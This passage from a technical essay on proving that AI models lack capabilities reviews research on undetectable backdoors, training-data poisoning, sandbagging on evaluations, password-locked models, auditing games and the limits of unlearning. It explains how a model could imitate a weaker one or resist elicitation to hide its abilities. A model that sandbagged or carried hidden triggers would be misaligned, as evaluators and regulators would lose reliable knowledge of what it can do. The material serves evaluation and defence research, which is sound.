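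Sälzer and colleagues also analyze how hard it is to decide whether an encoder with fixed-precision arithmetic accepts at least one input when inputs can be of any length. If such an encoder uses a repeating code for positions and accepts at least one input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, because any longer accepted input contains stretches that can be cut without changing the result. The problem for these encoders is therefore in NEXPTIME. If encoders may use any code for positions, the problem is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME. The hardness proofs use hard attention, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the proofs extend to softmax.

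*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* gives a higher bound for unique-hard-attention transformers. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts anything is complete for *EXPSPACE*, the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. So is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. The reason is that a small transformer can check a very long count. Given an input made of numbered blocks, it can compare each block's number with the one before and reject the input if any number is out of order. By stacking rows of such blocks, the proof obtains transformers whose size grows only polynomially in *n*, but whose shortest accepted input has at least

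$$2^{2^n}$$

rows. At *n* = 10 that is about 10^308, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

These two hardness results do not depend on an unproved belief about NP and co-NP. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE both contain problems outside NP, so no scheme of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every transformer of these kinds that accepts nothing. But an input with 10^308 rows fits in no context window. A commercial model's window is far shorter than its list of weights, so the case in which the length limit counts at its full value describes it better. For practical purposes, then, a deployed model raises a co-NP problem. The EXPSPACE result does not explain why such a model can't be certified, because it relies on inputs that nobody could type or store.

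### Behaviour that no efficient auditor can detect

Completeness results show that some models are hard to certify, but not how often such models occur in practice. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen instance, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases is useless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this stronger kind of hardness to the case of a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that the trainer can activate with a secret key. Here, someone with the key can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input, for example to make a bank's model approve a loan it would have refused.

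A backdoor is *undetectable* if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer produced. Whether a backdoor is undetectable can depend on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor with *black-box* access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while one with *white-box* access also has the full weights.

The consequence for certification takes a few steps. Let *H* be an honestly trained model, let *B* be the backdoored one, and let *A* be an efficient auditor that issues or refuses a certificate of absence. Undetectability means that

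$$\big|\Pr[A(H)\ \text{certifies}] - \Pr[A(B)\ \text{certifies}]\big| \le \varepsilon,$$

where *ε* is too small to matter. An auditor who almost never certifies a backdoored model must therefore almost never certify an honest one. Goldwasser and colleagues use the same reasoning about robustness. Even if a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, there could be a second classifier, indistinguishable from these, that a small change could fool on every input.

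*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box guarantee to neural networks in general, provided that honest developers obfuscate their models before release. *Obfuscation* rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code no longer shows how it works. The result also covers language models under a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) removes the limit on the auditor's computing power. Its honest and backdoored models come from almost the same probability distribution, so no test, however long, can reliably tell them apart. The hidden behaviour in this case is that two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

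| Guarantee | Models covered | Auditor's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random Fourier features, a method that trains one layer on top of random cosine features | White-box | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids of points (lattices) are hard |
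| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units | White-box | Finding a planted cluster in a random network of links is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates | White-box | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and limits on the later layers | White-box, unlimited computation | None for undetectability; standard cryptographic assumptions for the trainer's advantage |

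None of the white-box guarantees covers the kind of language model that companies release today. Kalavasis and colleagues come closest, but they call their constructions purely theoretical, and a regulator could refuse to certify obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues report that a user without the key to the 2022 lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so the backdoor gives the trainer no special power.

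Computational undetectability applies only to an auditor who receives the model and nothing else. An honest trainer might be able to supply a certificate that the auditor could not work out alone and that a dishonest trainer could not validly produce. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a version in which the trainer proves that it followed the agreed procedure, including the choice of random numbers. They point out that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the approach suits a client who is buying computing power better than one who is buying expertise.

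### Built networks and trained networks

The most common reply to the complexity results is that they concern the worst case. The puzzle network is built from a formula, whereas a language model gets its weights from training on text, and the theorems don't show that training produces hard puzzles. Feng and Stiller note that their constructions use idealized models, not the pretrained ones in their experiments. Practice with satisfiability partly supports the reply. Although the problem is NP-complete, engineers routinely solve industrial instances with a great many variables because those instances have structure that a solver can use.

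One of Feng and Stiller's results doesn't need a specially built network for each formula. They describe one idealized transformer with fixed weights that reads a formula at the start of its prompt and then a list of true-or-false values. It checks step by step whether the values satisfy the formula and emits a leak token if they do. Certifying this transformer over all completions of a given prefix is co-NP-complete. A capable language model that reliably follows instructions could presumably do the same. But the hard cases arise only if someone puts a hard formula into the fixed part of the prompt, and a developer who wants a certificate has no reason to do that.

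Bogdanov and colleagues pose a more serious difficulty for the reply. Their honest models are statistically almost the same as the backdoored ones, so they also contain pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. These pairs come from the random first layer, and under the cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find them. A common ingredient of machine learning can therefore contain a cryptographically hard problem that nobody put there.

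It also means that a literal claim of absence about one of these honest models would be false, even though no feasible search would refute it. A behaviour that no attacker could find is close to harmless if the concern is misuse, and a claim of absence could exclude such behaviours by assuming a limit on the attacker's computing power. But the same behaviour is the main danger if the concern is the trainer, who may hold a key. The result covers a narrow class of networks and concerns coinciding outputs rather than the performance of a task, so it does not show that language models contain undiscoverable skills.

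### Hidden conditions learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can't edit a model's weights may still be able to *poison* its training data by adding examples that train it to misbehave whenever the input meets a secret condition. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't hide the condition in the cryptographic sense if the condition affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

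The proof treats the attack as a learning algorithm. If poisoning works, the training procedure has used labelled examples of the condition to produce a model that recognizes it in new inputs. A defender who knows the procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too and get a model that recognizes the condition about as accurately. If no efficient algorithm can learn the condition, the attacker's training run can't have learned it either.

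Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One condition depended on the number at a single secret position. After training with 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. The other condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, which is much harder to learn. Both sides scored about 50% on it, the same as guessing. The attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their training lists, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule.

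These results are encouraging for models whose developers are honest but whose training data may have been tampered with. They also suggest that ordinary training is bad at instilling cryptographically hard conditions, which gives the worst-case reply some of the evidence it otherwise lacks. However, they don't certify that a model has no hidden condition. The theorem covers reconstructing a condition from labelled examples, not detecting whether one exists, and an auditor who wants to certify absence starts without any triggering examples. Kaneko also tried reconstructing conditions from examples that an automated search proposed after probing the attacked model for a known forbidden response. This worked when the condition required up to eight particular strings to appear together, but failed in most runs with ten.

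The cryptographic guarantees are also unaffected, because they concern a trainer who controls more than the labels. Kaneko's theorem offers little reassurance to a regulator who distrusts the developer.

### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

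Their introductory example is a program *P* that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, like a clock, but gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the defender draws a random number *u*, uses *P* to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses *P* again to add the two results. Modulo 10, with *x* = 3, *y* = 4 and *u* = 8, the first two answers are 1 and 6, which add up to 7. Each attempt makes three calls to *P*, so the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the process with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the defender never learns which inputs were bad.

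Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for some machine-learning tasks. Their method needs only black-box access to the suspect model and assumes only that its average accuracy is good, which the defender can measure. The cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. But the method requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree. For a nearly linear function, the number of calls to the model does not grow with the number of input variables, although the permitted error does.

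This weakens the step from "no auditor can detect it" to "nobody can have assurance". The assurance comes from the cleaning procedure and the known pattern of correct answers, so nobody has to inspect the model for a backdoor. There are two obstacles to using this method to certify that a language model lacks a capability. First, nobody has a simple formula for the right response to an arbitrary prompt. Second, even with such a formula, cleaning brings a model back towards correct answers, and for many dangerous questions the correct answer is the dangerous one. If a model can design a toxin because it has learned chemistry, cleaning would not remove that ability, since the model's answers don't deviate from the correct ones.

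### Faster proof search

AI systems now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line. A regulator wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote such a proof, only the checker and the statement being proved. If proofs that a model lacks a capability have been rare because nobody had the patience to find them, AI systems should make them much more common.

How much skill at mathematics helps depends on whether a reasonably short proof exists. Suppose a network emits the forbidden string exactly when its prompt describes a way to put 101 pigeons into 100 holes with no two sharing. The pigeonhole principle rules this out, so the network is safe. With one gate per condition, the network has about half a million gates. Most satisfiability solvers reason by *resolution*, a method that repeatedly combines two conditions into a new one, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution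 proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with the number of holes. Yet a counting argument proves the network safe in one sentence, since there are more pigeons than holes. A system that is good at mathematics could find this short proof where a standard solver would not finish in any practical time.

If NP and co-NP differ, the theorem about them implies that for some safe models, every proof of safety is too long to write down or check. A better prover, whether a person or an AI system, could not find a usable proof for these models. Even a proof that counts as short under the theorem can be impractical, because "short" there means polynomial. For a model with a trillion weights, a check that takes a number of steps equal to the cube of the model's size would take a machine doing 10^18 operations a second about 30 billion years.

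Better search also makes false claims of absence easier to refute, because any prompt that triggers the capability is short when the context window is short. If a capable system searches for both a proof and a counterexample and finds neither, the question stays open. We don't know which trained language models have short proofs of absence for which tasks. The complexity theorems don't tell us, because they concern whole classes of models rather than any particular set of trained weights.

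## The view that failed tests never show absence

Developers and governments mostly judge what a model can't do by testing it, but many of the people who run those tests think a failure shows very little. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task conclusively shows a model can do it. Tests therefore give a *lower bound* on capability but no upper bound, because a model that fails may still have the ability.

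The usual explanation for such a failure is that the testers didn't try hard enough. Testers can always try more *elicitation*, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Alternatively, the model may have performed below its ability, in which case harder questions and better tools might make no difference.

### What extra effort brings out

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, mention agents that run into a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often they may use a service, or a fragile web page element. In their experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, but a person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where some login details were. An automated benchmark that allowed no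 help might well have recorded a failure. The experiment cost about $1,000, so nobody is likely to repeat it hundreds of times to get an average.

A *scaffold* is the software around a model that controls when it plans, uses tools and checks its work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points when runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 when they were counted as failures. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on those questions the strongest of three Anthropic models depended on them most. The scaffold that did worst for Opus also had a slightly different set of tools, which may account for some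 of the gap. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so even the best scores probably understate what they can do.

A score also depends on how much a model may write. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Further training can raise a score too. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained a small public model on one correct worked answer (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Its score on a set of reasoning questions rose by ten points, although nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

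| Change to the test | Models and task | Gain in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scaffold instead of worst | Claude Opus 4.7, harder assistant questions | 28 | Starace |
| 10 million tokens instead of 1 million | Six models, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 11.7 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| 5 million tokens instead of 64,000 | Six models, Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | McFadyen and colleagues |
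| 30 million tokens instead of 16 million | Six models, SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| 10 million tokens instead of 16,000 | Six models, HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Repeated submissions instead of one | Six models, all five benchmarks | 6.4 to 17.3 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Training on one correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning questions | 10 | Taylor and colleagues |

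For hacking tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measures the effect by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it until the limit was at least 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

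A score that has stopped rising with more tokens may still be below the model's limit, because other changes to the test can raise it. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off by the usual 16,000 tokens, but letting them submit more than once raised their success rate on a pass-or-fail version of the same benchmark by 14 points. That figure credits a model with its best submission, so a user who can't tell which answer is best would gain less.

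Testers can easily fix part of this problem. If a claim of absence specifies an adversary budget of 50 million tokens and a named set of tools, they can use all of both. They can't try every prompt, though, and if the budget allows any scaffold, someone may write a better one next month. Published research often falls far short of even what testers can easily do. *Frontier Lag* found that among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclose whether it was on.

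### A judge that reads only the answer

*Sandbagging* is performing below one's ability on an evaluation. A model may choose to do this or be trained to do it. A developer can also cause it by accident, for example with an unlearning method that suppresses a skill without removing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that definition, a failed test is evidence of absence only if the model was trying.

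In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran turns this worry into a theorem. The theory describes evaluators and models by the distinctions they can draw. An agent's *partition* sorts all possible inputs into groups, and two inputs belong to the same group if the agent can't tell them apart. The one axiom is that an agent's reply depends on an input only through the group it belongs to. (A random seed counts as part of the input.)

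Mahran gives a small example in which each input is a worked solution with valid or flawed reasoning and a single digit from 0 to 9 as its final answer, so there are 20 possible inputs. The judge reads only the final answer, so it cannot distinguish a valid solution ending in 7 from a flawed one ending in 7. Its partition therefore has ten groups of two.

The judge gives an *echo test*: it sends a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to it as what it sent. If *P*<sub>A</sub>(*s*) is what judge *A* perceives in input *s*, a reply *y* passes when

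$$P_A(y) = P_A(s).$$

An examinee that reads both the reasoning and the answer can ignore the reasoning and send back a valid solution with the right final digit every time, which passes on all 20 inputs. A second examinee that can't see the reasoning would send the same replies, so the judge can't tell an examinee that can recognize flawed reasoning from one that can't. Mahran calls this *emulation from above*.

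A third examinee reads only the final answer and mistakes every 8 for a 3. A solution ending in 3 and a solution ending in 8 look identical to it, so it must give both the same reply. One reply can't end in both digits, so it fails at least one of them. This is *detection from below*. An agent can't act on a distinction it doesn't perceive, though it can always ignore one that it does.

The general proof of emulation is short. Suppose examinee *B* draws every distinction that some weaker agent *C* draws. Each of *B*'s groups then fits inside one of *C*'s, so there is a map *h* that turns what *B* perceives into what *C* would perceive. If *E*<sub>C</sub> is the rule by which *C* turns perceptions into replies, *B* can apply *h* and then *E*<sub>C</sub>:

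$$E_C\big(h(P_B(s))\big) = E_C\big(P_C(s)\big).$$

The right-hand side is *C*'s reply, so *B* and *C* now give the same reply to every input. Therefore, no evaluator that observes only replies can tell them apart.

Mahran also proves that the echo test is as informative about an examinee's partition as any test the judge can grade, provided that every question has an acceptable reply. An examinee can pass the echo test on every input exactly when it draws all the judge's distinctions, and then it also discriminates finely enough to pass the other tests. A pass therefore shows that the examinee discriminates at least as finely as the judge, but not how much more finely. A judge that draws finer distinctions raises this lower bound. If the judge in the example learns to read the reasoning, the examinee that ignored it starts to fail on flawed solutions. But the examinee that can't see the reasoning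 fails in exactly the same way, so the judge still can't tell whether an examinee is hiding the ability or lacks it. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating.

### Whether a model could carry out the imitation

The theorem establishes that a suitable rule for *B* exists, but not that *B* can find or compute it. Mahran explicitly treats this as a further ability outside the theory. To pass for a weaker model, a stronger one has to predict which questions the weaker model gets wrong and what kind of wrong answers it gives, which could be harder than answering correctly.

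For language models, nearly all the weight falls on this assumption. Under Mahran's definitions, a system that can copy its input word for word draws every possible distinction between inputs, and most language models can copy. The condition about partitions then holds almost automatically, even for a model with no skill worth hiding. What remains to settle is whether the model in front of the tester could compute a convincing imitation of a weaker one, and the partitions say nothing about that. (A clumsy imitation wouldn't necessarily give the model away. It would look like some other honest model, unless the testers knew what mistakes honest models make.)

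If a model behaves exactly like an incapable one on every prompt, no prompt elicits the capability. A claim that the unmodified weights lack the capability would then be true under the behavioural definition in the formula for capability absence, whatever knowledge the model might be said to have. The theorem threatens such a claim when the model imitates an incapable one on the prompts testers try but not on some others, or when the budget allows fine-tuning.

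The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning, because Mahran treats a model with new weights as a new agent. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out fine-tuning as an option for testers who are allowed to train the model, and researchers have spent several years studying how well it works.

### Recovering what a password unlocks

Hidden abilities are hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows for certain what is hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by building models whose hidden abilities were known. A *password-locked* model performs well on a task when its prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without using the password, and compared the result with the model's performance when given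 the password.

The experiments mostly used models of about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance hidden behind a password. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one easily recognizable kind of problem often unlocked performance on other kinds, and even abilities hidden behind a different password.

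Training on poor demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance, no matter how many the researchers used. On one task, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code, even training on good reference answers left a large gap. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for good outputs of its own) often recovered most of the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that elicitation may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations, which are among the abilities testers would most like to rule out.

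### Auditors against builders

Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by having one team try to hide models' abilities from a team of auditors. The first team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tasks unless a particular trigger was present, and the other three weren't made to underperform. Some of the models had distracting habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages mid-answer. The auditors, who didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

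The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended only Cedar for deployment. One of the honest models was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. They put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%, although the rules of the game encouraged extreme figures. This resembles an error that Mahran derives from the theory, in which a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment flags honest but weak models and misses a good imitator.

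The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They improved to two out of five, still slightly worse than tossing a coin for each. But training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both underperforming models on the tasks where they had been holding back. The auditors ran out of time before trying this on Oak's weak task, a set of hacking challenges. When researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

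But honest models sometimes improved after training too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Oak's own trigger raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so much of its 35-point gain from training was probably ordinary improvement. The auditors therefore couldn't tell from a jump in scores whether a model had been sandbagging.

For a claim of absence, that matters much less than it did in the game. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do a task needs its best score, not the reason an earlier score was lower. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train away possible sandbagging instead of relying on detecting it. The training has to be on the right task, though. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't improve Oak's hacking score, and training the models to stop refusing requests didn't recover any hidden performance.

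### Mixed results since then

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a technique that alters a model's internal states while it runs. The technique did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On models that other researchers had released, it recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden performance in two Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model.

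Detectors that look for deception in a model's internal activity have a mixed record too. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites findings that their performance varies from model to model and that they generalize poorly across types of deception. A negative result from such a detector is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't being deceptive.

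Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that test models can resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on correct examples quickly recovered the capabilities they were withholding.

Testers may be too weak to write correct examples. Ryd and colleagues studied this problem in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), using models they had trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reliably brought out the hidden performance, even with supervisors weaker than the model, but neither method worked reliably alone. According to the abstract, the model must also be unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise it can perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards.

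That condition is crucial for a developer who wants good work from a deployed model, but it is less of a problem for someone testing for absence. If a model solves the task during reinforcement learning, that success disproves the claim of absence, even if the model later stops solving it. The dangerous case for a tester is a model that never succeeds at any stage, including training.

### What a failure after training is worth

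Negative results vary in strength, though sceptics about testing sometimes write as if they were all equally empty. A model may still fail after testers have trained it in several ways on correct demonstrations of the task and given it a generous budget of tokens and tools. At least one of these methods would have exposed a hidden ability in most of the test models that researchers have built, so this failure is much better evidence of absence than a failure on a quick set of prompts.

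A rough calculation shows how much better. Let *h* be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability but hides it, and let *r* be the probability that training would bring a hidden ability out. Assume that a model without the ability fails. Then

$$\Pr[\text{hidden} \mid \text{still fails}] = \frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)}.$$

Suppose the probability *h* that a model has a hidden ability is 20% before testing, and *r* is the chance that a test would reveal the ability if it existed. If *r* is 95%, a failed test lowers the probability of a hidden ability to about 1.2%. If *r* is 50%, the probability falls only to about 11%. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on *r*, which nobody has measured for the models that matter. Even if a method had worked on all eleven models in a random sample of the relevant kind, its failure rate could still be as high as 24% at 95%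 confidence. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few for quantitative guarantees.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that the model lacked the ability and the training taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical in a model's behaviour before training. Success after training therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model already had the ability. Failure is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence of absence, since the training neither brought out an existing ability nor taught a new one.

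Turning such evidence into a bound would take an extra premise. Write *T* for the testers' whole training procedure, and, as before, *F* for the permitted fine-tuning procedures and *P* for the permitted prompts. The premise is

$$\big(\exists f \in F,\ \exists p \in P:\ f(M) \text{ succeeds on } p\big) \;\Rightarrow\; T(M) \text{ succeeds on the test}.$$

The premise is that if anything within the budget could make the model do the task, the testers' training would have made it pass. Given that premise, a failed test does prove absence. But once the model has failed, the premise is true exactly when the capability is absent, so proving it for that one model is no easier than proving absence directly. A proof would have to come from some general fact about how models of this kind learn. So far there is only experimental evidence, which supports the premise as a rule of thumb with known exceptions.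 Anyone who bases a safety case on a failed test has to argue that the rule of thumb holds for their model.

The main difficulty is that the record comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to underperform. This took a limited amount of extra training, so it may not be surprising that a little more training removes the underperformance. A habit that a model picked up over the whole of its original training could be harder to remove. The Decoder makes this point in its report on the study by Ryd and colleagues, and adds that the tasks were short and had a single step. In a long project, a model could underperform in subtler ways, such as reading the wrong data file, which are difficult to distinguish from honest mistakes.

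A model that arrived at sandbagging through its own reasoning could be easier or harder to detect than the models Taylor and colleagues trained directly to underperform. Their models didn't need to work out when or how to underperform. A model that had to work this out might need to do so partly in its chain of thought, where a tester could read it. But it might also adapt to attempts to draw out the hidden capability, which a password-locked model doesn't do. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

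It is also hard to find out whether elicitation has missed a capability in an ordinary model. With a password-locked model, researchers can enter the password and see what their method missed. An ordinary model has no password, so a failure to elicit a capability it has would look the same as a correct finding of absence, at least until someone else found a way to elicit it.

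## The view that a removed capability can be worked out again

Fine-tuning a password-locked model brings out an ability that was already in its weights. Shumailov and colleagues consider a model with no such hidden ability, because its developer either trained it without the relevant documents or achieved the equivalent through exact unlearning. They argue that a user can still get the model to use the missing knowledge by describing it in the prompt. This relies on *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to take up a new task from a description or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

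### Tigers and zebras

Their example has six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A model combines them into three concepts:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cat} &= \text{ears} \land \text{eyes} \land \text{tail} \\
\text{tiger} &= \text{cat} \land \text{big} \land \text{striped} \\
\text{zebra} &= \text{big} \land \text{striped} \land \text{gallops}
\end{aligned}$$

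Suppose the developer doesn't want the model to reason about tigers and removes that concept perfectly. All the features that defined a tiger are still in the model, because it also uses them to represent cats and zebras. A user then writes that a "florp" is a big, striped cat and asks about florps. If the model can reason from a definition, it can answer, and its answers are about tigers.

The developer could also try deleting a feature. To stop the model from defining a tiger, the developer would have to delete at least one of ears, eyes, tail, big and striped. But each deletion would also remove something the model was allowed to know. Without ears, eyes or a tail, it could no longer define a cat, and without big or striped, it could no longer define a zebra. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict when a developer wants a model to help with school chemistry but not with explosives.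 Removing every document that uses the word "bomb" leaves the chemistry in place, and a user can describe a bomb without using the word.

This argument is informal, with no supporting theorem or experiment. It depends on two assumptions, that retained features are enough to define the forbidden concept and that the model reasons well from new definitions. The first fails for a stranger's phone number, which isn't a combination of things the model already knows. The argument is another reason not to treat a certificate of exact unlearning as a certificate of absence, but it doesn't show that absence can't be proved.

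Missing knowledge can come back in three ways. The model may deduce it from facts it kept, it may have inferred it during training from traces scattered across documents that nobody removed, or a user or search tool may supply it. The evidence is better for some of these than for others.

### Deduction from facts the model kept

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use invented families to study whether a removed fact can be deduced from those that remain. In one example, a developer removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, the removed fact follows from these two and a rule about families.

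Let *K* be the facts a model holds, *R* the rules of inference, and Ω(*K*, *R*) everything that follows from the facts by applying the rules over and over. Removing a set of facts *U* *deeply unlearns* the fact *k* if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\, R).$$

With finitely many people and relationships, a computer can check this condition by applying the rules until nothing new appears and then looking for *k* among the results. This can prove that a fact can't be deduced, provided that *K* and *R* are complete, but nobody has either list for a real model.

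The researchers trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing facts from one another. They then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with each of four unlearning methods. Blocking every deduction of a single fact could require removing more than ten others. On average, no method removed 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping 80% of the rest. The facts lost unintentionally were mostly closely related to the target, as one would expect from the zebra example. When gradient ascent (training in reverse on the unwanted fact) had removed 80% of the necessary facts from the two largest models, they retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

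Real-world facts are less orderly than a family tree, and often support a good guess about a missing fact but not a deduction. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on real facts from an encyclopedic database. After unlearning, they collected the related facts that the model still held with confidence, and a separate language model scored how strongly those facts implied the one that was meant to be forgotten. In most settings, unlearning appeared at least 20% less effective than when they tested only the target fact. For example, one model had become unsure that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still held that the firm was known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building.

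Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to remove the supporting facts too, using the Harry Potter novels and models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. That makes four supporting facts on two paths, one through each parent. Forgetting who Ron's parents are is enough to break both paths. Wang and colleagues search for the supporting paths and then compute a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of facts that breaks every path found. The results below are for the larger model, Gemma4-31B-Base, with gradient ascent and 100 target facts. An effectiveness of 1 means that every supporting path in the test was broken.

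| Facts removed | Effectiveness | Share of neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and a minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Removing all the support ruined the model, and the minimum cut avoided this by leaving much of the support in place. The search found some support for 93% of the targets on this model, but only about half as many valid paths as a search of a reference database, and a single missed path may be enough to recover a fact. On the 27-billion-parameter model, average effectiveness fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a developer who wants to remove a field of knowledge has far more than 200 targets.

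None of these three studies had the unlearned model carry out the deduction. Wu and colleagues computed it from the rules, Wei and colleagues gave it to a second model, and Wang and colleagues measured confidence in the supporting facts. The studies show that the supporting facts survive unlearning. That is enough to compromise a secret, since a person can extract the facts and combine them. But a claim that a model can't perform a task is false only if the model can also combine them within the permitted budget.

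### Traces scattered through training data

A developer can filter documents before training to keep forbidden facts out of the data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines whether a model could still infer those facts from hints spread over many documents, none of which gives the answer.

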